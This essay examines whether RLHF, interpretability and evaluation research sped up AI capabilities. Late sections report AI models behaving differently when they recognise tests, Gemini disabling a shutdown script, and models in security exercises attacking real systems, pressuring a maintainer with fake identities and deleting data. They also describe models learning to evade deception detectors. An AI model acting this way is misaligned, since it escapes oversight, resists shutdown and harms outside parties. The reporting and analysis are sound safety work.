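RLHF works on language models only if they are capable enough to learn from the feedback, and at OpenAI this became an argument for making them larger. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, ran OpenAI's safety team. According to Ngo, he pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, partly on the grounds that stronger models would help alignment research. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for a "meaningful conversation about human values and preferences".

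Irving told the author Sebastian Mallaby that his team had struggled to make language models obey instructions and had decided to make the models stronger. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported the scaling of GPT-2. In the discussion of his own post, Christiano says that the best argument that safety researchers did harm concerns their role in training language models rather than their work on RLHF.

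Ngo describes a similar sequence at DeepMind. Its leaders expected general intelligence to come from agents that learn in virtual worlds and paid little attention to the first GPT models. Irving arrived knowing that OpenAI had already built much larger models. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had doubted that the method would work but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

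People at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer route to general intelligence than agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning. If so, speeding up language models could have been good for safety even though it brought powerful AI closer. Ngo thinks language models turned out to be a crucial bottleneck, so work on them contributed very directly to capabilities, which could be true even if they were also the safer route.

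### The founding and funding of Anthropic

Each of the three companies had founders who worried about AI. Shane Legg gave talks about the danger before he co-founded DeepMind, and OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission included safety. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has sought a "middle way", hoping to make other companies compete on safety.

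Ngo objects that Amodei's work at OpenAI helped to start the race that Anthropic was supposed to improve. Anthropic's first paper presented its language assistant as a laboratory for alignment, but the researchers had to invent the assistant before they could align it. Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT. A reader of Ngo's essay wondered whether even this was good, since releasing first might have given Anthropic much of the public influence that OpenAI now has.

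Two of the largest donors to AI safety, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares. Tallinn has defended his investment in an online discussion, saying that Anthropic would certainly have raised as much without the two of them, perhaps on better terms, because prominent AI founders have no trouble finding money. He thinks that in most alternative histories, venture capitalists would have funded the company from the start.

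If Tallinn is right, his money barely sped up AI but changed who receives the profits. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety, which venture capitalists would not have done. He acknowledges that the policy works badly if powerful AI arrives before he can sell his shares. Anthropic's stock market listing in November should make selling easier.

Tallinn also thinks it plausible that having investors like him who cared about safety helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, and he believes the founders wanted to keep the profit motive out of their early strategy. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest, mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans. Tallinn had the same worry, but a world in which he declined doesn't seem obviously better to him.

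One critic suggested that the wider community could have refused to support Anthropic, which might have deprived it of staff and goodwill as well as money, but accepted that venture capitalists might have invested a few hundred million dollars anyway. Tallinn's argument is much stronger for one investor than for a whole community, because some of the people who could have replaced him belonged to that community.

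### Ngo's reading of people's motives

Ngo thinks many of the safety arguments for this work were rationalisations. People who wanted to work on something important and prestigious could nearly always find a story in which it helped safety. He is particularly suspicious of overhang arguments. One person justifies speeding up algorithms by saying that computing power will limit progress later, while another defends spending more on computing power. If people accept every such argument, nothing is left to slow AI down later.

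As evidence, Ngo says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang of computing power, but Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories. He also says that people at the three companies called language models safer than reinforcement learning, and then added reinforcement learning to language models. Ngo also complains that Christiano's defence of RLHF did not originally mention ChatGPT.

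Other evidence points the other way. Christiano left OpenAI to do theoretical research at a small non-profit, an odd move for someone seeking power or prestige. Even Yudkowsky publicly praised the team's follow-up paper on summarising text, because it measured how the method fails when optimised too far. Ngo said this made him a little more inclined to think RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time. He also withdrew an accusation that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on how performance grows with scale, after readers told him that OpenAI had delayed it for about six months.

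People can also reach different conclusions without deceiving themselves. One reader pointed out that someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research will worry less about making those systems more capable. RLHF had the same effect whether or not its developers understood their own motives. Their motives matter more when a funder is deciding whether to trust their estimates of what their next project will do.

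### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Christiano still stands behind his work. He thinks safety researchers account for a small part of AI progress, and he also argues that alignment research needed RLHF as a first step. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate so that a person can judge their claims, also involve learning from expensive human judgements. Building the simple version shows where it fails and teaches researchers how to turn theory into working systems. It is also hard to interest anyone in the ways RLHF might fail if nobody has tried it.

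He also argues that delay would have created an overhang, because without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly. He would prefer that the first AI powerful enough to transform society need a $10 billion training run rather than a $1 billion one, because investors would then have less room to increase spending suddenly. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so he wants progress to be slow at that stage even if it is faster beforehand. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of delay.

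Christiano does admit one large miscalculation. He expected debate and related methods to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on methods suited to smaller models. Others have suggested leaving RLHF to the companies that needed it for their products, while safety researchers studied the problems it wouldn't solve.

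One reader of Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that his work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most research mainly causes things to be done sooner or differently, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is right, but if RLHF was coming anyway, the benefits he can claim shrink as much as the harms.

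### How large was the speed-up?

In the discussion of Christiano's post, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano at first found this implausibly large, but the two had defined investment differently. Habryka counted all AI spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. An extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano was happy to accept an increase of that size.

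They still disagreed about how much time this represented. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money was aimed more directly at general intelligence than most AI spending, and because ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He also worried that involving more large companies would make regulation harder. Someone replied that large companies often welcome regulation that hurts their smaller rivals, and that a sudden shock might increase public support for regulation.

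| Source of the estimate | What would have to be absent | Resulting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |
| A reader of Ngo's essay | All of the AI safety community's contributions to capabilities | At most 2 to 4 years |

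These are all guesses, and much of the range comes from the middle column. Christiano's guess of a few days is compatible with Habryka's guess of a few months, since one person's work is only a small part of what made ChatGPT possible.

Estimates for individuals don't have to add up to the estimate for the group. Suppose three teams are close to releasing a chatbot. If any one of them gave up, chatbots would arrive a month later, but if all three gave up, they would arrive 18 months later. Each team can truthfully say that it sped up chatbots by only one month, although together they sped them up by 18. Ngo thinks something like this happened in 2022, when people motivated by alignment were deeply involved in similar systems at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and justified their work by saying that someone else would do it. Individual estimates can also add up to too much. If a company needed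 both of its founders, each founder can claim the company's whole effect, and the two claims add up to twice that effect.

A useful estimate also has to account for what would have happened otherwise, and when. Habryka thought RLHF was not inevitable, because the only other capabilities-focused company that had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano thought Schulman's team would have found RLHF or something equally good anyway. He also thought that by the time OpenAI released GPT-4, less than four months after ChatGPT, the public would have noticed how capable language models were.

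### Delaying a training run and releasing an idea

Turning any of this into calendar time requires a model of AI progress, and using one can change the answer a great deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure the group thinks is slightly too low.

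On this estimate, each day of delay to the training run postpones dangerous AI by little more than an hour and a half. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run can start with better methods, and rival companies don't have to wait. A shorter delay can matter more if it is repeated. Lifland estimates that waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks, provided the rule stayed in force while AI was speeding up its own development.

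Publishing an idea is different, because every company can use it and nobody can take it back. Suppose a published method makes the whole field progress 1% faster. Over three years, it brings powerful AI about 11 days closer, several times the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay. If somebody else would have published the method 18 months later, the effect is about half as large. But if the method also makes AI profitable, the extra investment keeps speeding up the field after those 18 months. Competitors can also respond to a successful product even if its makers never publish how it works.

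Keeping an idea private is most useful when nobody else is likely to find it soon. According to Ngo, the researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, more than a year before it became mainstream, and didn't publicise it widely. Another researcher had urged EleutherAI, an open-source AI group, not to publicise it either, but is now unsure whether this made any difference and might not do it again.

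Safety benefits spread in the same way. If RLHF makes models less likely to deceive or harm their users, every company that copies it gets the benefit. A delay at one company gives its own researchers more time to prepare, but does little to make other companies' models safer.

### Was the effect good or bad?

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI whose work is hard for people to check, agreed in a reply to Ngo that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable and so sped up its development. But he thought Ngo had assumed, without showing it, that the benefits were almost zero. Today's systems could cause great damage and mostly don't. Many also write out their reasoning in a form people can read and monitor. Marks thinks building AI from language models helped with both, although he now finds the overhang arguments weak.

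Ngo replied that some things had gone much better than expected, but he put most of this down to luck. He also said that nobody could reliably evaluate the alternatives Marks was asking about, which would make it just as hard to show that the work did harm. Another reader objected that some people had always accepted some acceleration in exchange for other benefits, and that nobody can show they failed by their own standards without comparing the acceleration with those benefits.

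The overhang argument is also hard to settle. Ngo thinks it fails if AI systems can soon improve their own software rapidly, because progress will then no longer depend on getting more chips. A reader answered that this rapid improvement would still be slower if it began earlier, when fewer chips existed. But ChatGPT also encouraged companies to buy more chips, which the same reader acknowledged could undo the advantage of starting earlier.

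The estimates can at least show what the disagreement depends on. In the earlier inequality, a project is net-negative if *c* × *D* is greater than *a* × *V*. Christiano guesses that he accelerated AI by a few tenths of a percent in 2017–2020. If *c* is 0.3%, and we keep the made-up values of 100 for *V* and 300 for *D*, he did more good than harm if he supplied more than 0.9% of alignment progress in those years. That would be a modest share for a leading researcher in a very small field. But 0.3% is also 300 times the side effect per person in the earlier example. The AI industry was smaller then and Christiano was an unusual case, but this supports the reader's suspicion that alignment researchers might accelerate AI far out of proportion to their numbers.

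Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which on his figures is a speed-up of 4 to 8 weeks, or about 1.3% to 2.6% of the six years from 2017 to 2022. With the same values of *V* and *D*, RLHF would need to have supplied about 4% to 8% of all alignment progress in that time to do more good than harm. Someone who regards RLHF as the foundation for later methods will think it easily did. Ngo, who thinks the field made little meaningful progress, might disagree even if he accepted every other number.

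A few small teams therefore had effects that people measure in billions of dollars or in weeks of worldwide AI progress, and people still disagree about whether those effects were good or bad overall. It is less clear that screening for harm would have helped. In 2017, a funder looking at RLHF would have seen a method for training simulated robots, developed by people with a serious interest in safety. By about 2021, Habryka was warning people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. He remembers Christiano answering that if that were true, companies would already be working on it.

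## Is interpretability research more likely to be harmful or merely useless?

RLHF sped up AI because it worked. Interpretability research has had fewer practical successes. Some critics fear that understanding neural networks will help companies build more powerful ones, while others doubt that anyone will understand networks well enough to make much difference. If the doubters are right, the research is less likely to do harm, since a method too weak to help with alignment is probably too weak to help with capabilities.

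Some people fear that interpretability research could do harm by making networks easier to improve. Researchers mostly improve networks today by changing a design, training it and seeing whether it performs better. Someone who knew how a network carried out a task could find the part that was failing or wasting computation and fix it directly. Trial and error also gets more expensive as models grow, which may lead capabilities researchers to look for ideas in interpretability.

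In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares argued for keeping some of this research private. He called interpretability some of the best research that many people can pursue in small steps. He guessed the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he thought secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected a field successful enough to matter would find serious capabilities improvements before it solved the safety problem, and would need to go private before then. He suggested a network of researchers across organisations who would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance the frontier. This arrangement would be much looser than MIRI's secrecy policy. He also thought people who want AI insights kept private should worry first about capabilities research, which was being done in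 the open.

One reader replied that Soares had underestimated the drawbacks of secrecy by treating interpretability as a search for a few big insights. The reader argued that if interpretability mainly produces software that everyone uses to inspect their models, it will improve through thousands of small contributions, as other open-source tools have. The reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner to get such tools. That is a lot to give up, since even Habryka's guess for the effect of releasing ChatGPT was only 8 to 16 weeks.

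### Deciding what to publish

In April 2023 two alignment researchers proposed a publication test that compares how much a result would advance alignment with how much it could advance capabilities. Under this test, researchers would publish work with little potential to improve AI systems widely, but would first show work with a lot of potential to a few trusted people.

The two researchers saw a difficulty with their own proposal. They expected the benefits and dangers to grow together, because a better understanding of networks is more useful for every purpose. The lack of harm so far might only mean that interpretability was too far behind the best models to be useful. They also expected a few publications to have most of the impact, so five harmless minor papers would be little evidence that a major one was safe.

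The people they consulted disagreed about how much this mattered. Ngo thought publishing almost all interpretability work was clearly good. Neel Nanda, who now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought research too harmful to publish was usually not worth doing, so the choice of project mattered more than the choice to publish. He told newcomers to relax, because a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone speed up AI. Another researcher thought that reliably detecting deception would require enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone with that understanding could probably make AI far more capable.

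The test also has to be applied early, when a result's uses are hardest to predict. Early RLHF would probably have passed.

### Hungry Hungry Hippos

The example people cite most often is H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a network design from December 2022. Most language models use attention, which compares each piece of a text with the earlier pieces, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation. H3 replaces attention with a state space model, which keeps a running summary of the text so far. Doubling the length then only slightly more than doubles the computation, which makes longer texts practical.

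A running summary can lose details that the model needs later. To work out what such models were missing, H3's designers drew on Anthropic's research into induction heads. These are parts of a network that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text, an induction head that reaches "Harry" again will predict "Potter". The H3 paper adapts Anthropic's account to sketch how a small attention model could solve associative recall, a test in which a model sees pairs of symbols, is later given one symbol, and must supply its partner. Hyena's designers, who built on H3, wrote that their work would not have been possible without such research.

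*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online post about H3, concludes that the danger of publishing interpretability research is no longer just theoretical. Its author did not expect H3 or Hyena to shorten timelines much, but took the downsides of publishing more seriously because of them. The author still considered publishing extremely valuable as well as risky, and did not reach a verdict.

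One of the two researchers behind the publication test replied that H3 should barely change anyone's mind. People had credited interpretability for advances before, but the researcher knew of none that had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Extra structure in a network also rarely keeps helping as models get larger. But the exceptions, such as attention, have been extremely important, so one successful idea from interpretability could still have a very large effect.

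H3 has had more influence than either of them expected. Mamba, a 2023 state space design, takes part of its structure from H3, and NVIDIA and IBM have released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. But these models are not among the most capable, and research on state space models began before Anthropic's paper on induction heads, so Anthropic's contribution, though real, was probably small.

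When Soares separately asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities, a commenter challenged others to name one major advance that had depended decisively on research into how networks work. The only specific answer was Hyena. The commenter believed that this research had almost no side effects on capabilities, and that researchers could check for them by measuring a method's effect on general performance as well as on safety, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. But that check would have missed H3, because Anthropic's paper described existing models without improving them, and the side effect came when other people used its ideas to design something new.

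One commenter on the case study thought interpretability was net-negative. They argued that most new insights will go towards capabilities, because far more people work on capabilities than on alignment and capabilities are easier to improve. They counted many more papers using interpretability to improve performance than to align models, and wanted researchers to study only topics directly relevant to alignment, such as a model's values.

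Another commenter pointed out a gap in this argument. Capabilities may be easier to improve because there are already many ways to do it, in which case one more adds little. If alignment has almost no methods that work, a single new one could be decisive. Counting papers can't settle this, because the value of a new method depends on what people could do without it.

### The argument that it achieves too little

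The best-known critique of the field's usefulness is Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He examined Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI and rejected most of them. His main objection was that there is probably a better way to do anything someone might want to do with interpretability. If an AI company announced that it had caught a model being deceptive, he would expect it to have done so with ordinary prompting.

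He especially criticised the idea that researchers could make a model safe by listing every concept it represents and looking for dangerous ones. A pattern that responds to guns might belong to a model planning violence or to one that can recognise a gun in a photograph. Dangerous behaviour can also come from a combination of harmless parts, just as the danger of a chemical is hard to predict from its atoms.

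Charbel-Raphaël also thought the field was taking too many people from other work. In one advanced AI safety course in 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were about interpretability. Even useful projects would be a poor use of talent if the students could have done more good elsewhere.

His essay also gave several arguments that interpretability could be harmful, including that it could shorten AI timelines. When he later reviewed the essay, he concluded that he had probably been wrong about timelines, since interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities and seemed better at removing abilities than adding them. But he still could not name an interpretability technique that beat more ordinary methods on a realistic task. He also still worried about false confidence, which can do harm even if the research doesn't work. He quoted a report that a policy memo had dismissed AI safety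 advocates on the grounds that interpretability was already solved.

Ngo strongly disagreed with Charbel-Raphaël's original essay. He argued that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand, so it is a mistake to judge new science by whether anyone can already describe its uses. This is a good reason to fund some research without a clear application, but the argument applies equally to harmful uses that nobody has imagined.

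### A test of sparse autoencoders

By 2024 the field had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, each of which usually helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite this activity as a combination of features, drawn from a large set, with only a few active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that a person can recognise.

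In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether these features were useful for a practical task, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They used Google's 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Some harmless requests looked dangerous, such as an instruction to count the words in an alarming sentence.

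The team compared the sparse autoencoder with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, in this case 4,046. The main test used a further 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks the probe had not seen. The team expected the autoencoder to do better on these prompts, because a detector that used only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training examples.

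Instead, the linear probe did better on the new prompts. It scored above 0.999, where 1 means that every harmful prompt gets a higher score than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that used only the best single feature from the autoencoder could not properly separate the training examples. With about 20 features, it separated them and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

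The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity instead of the original. This probe scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts, which suggests that the reconstruction lost some of the relevant information.

The autoencoder did help expose a flaw in the data. One of its most successful features responded to question marks, and it succeeded because the harmless examples included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team corrected this and other accidental differences before comparing the autoencoder with the linear probe. The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because without the correction the probe might have learned the same false clues and done worse on new prompts.

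However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which describes the same project, says the researchers "really wanted SAEs to win". But promising early results kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

Smith and colleagues said their own result would not have been enough to change their plans, but other teams had reported similarly disappointing results on different tasks. Smith's team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They still saw value in looking inside models. They expected linear probes, which also read a model's internal activity, to be a way to monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour using little compute.

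### Google DeepMind changes course

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead choose problems that matter for safety, try the simplest methods first, and measure success by results on practical tasks. It thought its earlier work on sparse autoencoders had gone slowly because it had measured how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity without knowing how accurate they needed to be to be useful.

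The team said it made the change because progress had been disappointing and more capable models offered new opportunities. It did not cite a fear of speeding up AI. So a worry about magnitude led a major laboratory to redirect its interpretability research.

The team's favourite example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had fallen to zero, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested, then subtracted that pattern as the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind considers it possible but unlikely that subtracting the pattern itself caused some of the misbehaviour. If it didn't, a crude intervention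 fixed a safety test that had stopped working, and the much more elaborate sparse autoencoders did no better.

Sometimes the simplest way to explain a model's behavior doesn't involve its internals. The team investigated why Gemini, Google's main model, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. This supports Charbel-Raphaël's view that there is often an easier way than studying a model's internals.

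Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a more hopeful account of the same difficulties. They treat the field's weaknesses as problems to solve, and say that many of the practical benefits depend on better methods and a clearer idea of how to apply them to particular goals. Several people, including Nanda, worked on both this review and the negative results, so the two accounts don't come from rival camps. A young field can have serious problems and still be worth funding, but a list of open problems does not show that anyone will solve them in time.

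Nanda told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he had once thought interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, but now saw a high chance of a medium-sized benefit. He thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead, but that a tool that detects most of what a model is thinking most of the time would still help as one safeguard among several. He repeated the case for practical tests in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

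The main argument against this change is that basic science may produce a few discoveries so valuable that they outweigh many smaller successes, and a team that gives each idea two weeks to show promise could miss them. Google DeepMind accepts that this might be true and wants part of the field to keep exploring, but argues that curiosity-driven work already attracts too many researchers. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical post, argues that the practical approach will select whatever performs well on tests, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

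Suppose practical interpretability has a 60% chance of doing 40 units of good, an expected value of 24. If completely understanding neural networks would do 1,000 units of good, attempting it is the better bet when the chance of success is above 2.4%. Experts could easily disagree about whether that chance is 1% or 5%, and no experiment with today's sparse autoencoders can settle the question.

If complete understanding would also bring powerful AI sooner, and that would do 500 units of harm, success is worth only 500 units and the ambitious project needs a chance of success above 4.8%. If the harm would be more than 1,000 units, success would be bad overall, and the evidence that ambitious interpretability is failing would be good news.

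The evidence that interpretability research has little effect is much better than the evidence that it does harm. Researchers who wanted sparse autoencoders to succeed compared them with simple alternatives, and the alternatives usually performed better. The evidence of harm consists mainly of H3, its successors and arguments about what might happen if the field improves. The difference is partly because usefulness is easier to test. A team can compare two detectors on the same prompts, but nobody can rerun the past few years without Anthropic's paper on induction heads. AI companies also keep many design decisions secret, so outsiders could miss some of the side effects.

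### Using interpretability to steer training

A stronger reason to worry about the sign has appeared since H3. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use these tools during training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, from February 2026, describes a model that learns from examples of arithmetic written in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches it both arithmetic and pirate talk. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to split each change that training would make into parts with recognisable labels, so that developers can keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate talk.

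Better control over what a model learns could help with alignment, because models often learn things from their training data that nobody intended. It is also a capability. Goodfire expects its methods to let models learn from fewer examples and to give "a dramatically better return to scale". H3's designers used research that others had done for different reasons, but Goodfire is aiming for more efficient training from the start.

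Goodfire's first practical project uses a probe that detects when a model is making things up. According to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with two of Goodfire's leaders, the probe both steers the model while it runs and supplies a reward during further training. A model that makes fewer things up is safer in some ways but also a better product. Hendrycks and Mazeika raised the same problem about research on truthfulness.

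Interpretability research also poses a danger unrelated to timelines. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* describes the common objection that if developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds bad thoughts, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. The developers would then lose one of their few independent checks on the model.

Suppose that 10% of candidate models are deceptive, and that a detector catches 90% of these without raising false alarms. A model that passes has about a 1.1% chance of being deceptive. If training against the detector reduces the share it catches to 30%, and the share of deceptive models stays the same, that chance rises to about 7.2%. A company that didn't notice the change would underestimate this risk more than sixfold.

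Goodfire says it has found ways to reduce this problem. In the project on made-up answers, the probe runs on a copy of the model that training doesn't change, which makes it harder for the model to learn to evade the probe. The probe could still detect the model's made-up answers after the model had trained on billions of tokens (words or parts of words). This is encouraging, but making things up is a fairly simple failure, and a model trying to deceive its developers might be harder to catch.

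Goodfire also suggests training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another, though a model that learned to evade the first set might also evade the second. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, has said he would endorse using these methods in a risky setting, such as training a frontier model, only after someone finds a strong solution to this problem. He doesn't expect the leading AI companies to be important customers, partly because they could develop the technology themselves. A critic replied that one of them might buy Goodfire.

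## Do evaluations restrain AI developers or help them?

Training a model against a detector can leave its developers falsely reassured, and ordinary tests of behaviour can do the same. Supporters of evaluations hope they will restrain developers by triggering safeguards, informing governments and exposing weak claims about safety. But evaluations might also do harm in four ways:

- Developers may use a test as a training target, so that whoever builds a hard test helps them build a stronger model.
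- Testers who are trying to find out what a model can do may discover how to get more out of it.
- The test may itself cause damage.
- A good result may give false comfort, and lead a company to release a system without precautions it would otherwise have taken.

### FrontierMath as a target

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on it, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public the same day.

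In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many people who worked on the problems had not known about the funding. It said that contractors should know, before they agree to do the work, whether it might advance capabilities.

Epoch AI replied in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI had needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. But the contract had never stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them. The Decoder quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch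 for it before testing the model on the withheld problems.

Scores have since risen much faster than people expected. In an October 2026 review of AI forecasts, Benjamin Todd recalls predicting 32% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

Nobody in the dispute produced evidence that the benchmark caused any progress, but it could have done so in several ways. The crudest would be for OpenAI to train on the solutions, which would raise its scores without making its models much better at mathematics. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to do this. The 50 withheld problems provide a weak check, since a model that had memorised solutions would do worse on them than on the other 250. If a model can really solve 90% of the problems, however, chance could easily produce a gap of several points, so only a gap of about nine points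 or more would be convincing.

OpenAI could also have used the problems to choose between training methods, keeping whichever scored better. That would have helped OpenAI, and the LessWrong post repeats a second-hand report that it did this. The benchmark would have been most useful for this purpose at mid-range scores. A model that scores 2% solves six of the 300 problems and one that scores 94% fails 18, so at either extreme a comparison between two methods depends on very few problems.

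Third, impressive scores may attract investment. OpenAI featured the o3 result in its marketing, but without it the company would have had other o3 results to advertise.

Even if FrontierMath helped OpenAI, Epoch AI probably made little difference, because OpenAI could have paid other mathematicians to write problems. Coefficient Giving still funded Epoch AI after the dispute, giving $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath and $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, according to Epoch AI.

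### Getting more out of a model

To find out what a model could do for a skilled attacker, a tester has to bring out its full ability. Researchers call this elicitation, and it can mean giving the model tools, better instructions or more time. If the tester finds a better method, ordinary users can benefit from it too. A tester could easily make a discovery like chain-of-thought prompting, which Janus chose not to publicise.

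This harm is still mostly hypothetical, partly because outside testers have little chance to get more out of a model than its developers do. METR, a research group that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about their safety, had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its assessment (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic's staff have far more time with their models and a strong commercial reason to get the most out of them.

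Published evaluations might still help a company's rivals. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies also have commercial reasons to keep secrets, but if Anthropic is right, publishing the whole assessment would have had a capabilities externality. Redaction prevents this, but it means outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

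### Tests that caused damage

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to see the most the models could do.

In ten of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it thought that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The activity went unnoticed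 for three days.

AISI partly blamed its own decisions. It had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable, nobody was monitoring the runs live, and mistakes in some versions of the task made them look impossible to solve as intended. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that AISI and the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given how AISI had set up the test.

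Anthropic's own tests did more damage. Anthropic describes four incidents in which models broke into real systems during security exercises that an outside partner had built. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one incident, 15 outside systems installed malicious software that Mythos 5 had published, and the model then got into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data from a real company in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic did not find the earliest incident, from January 2026, until August.

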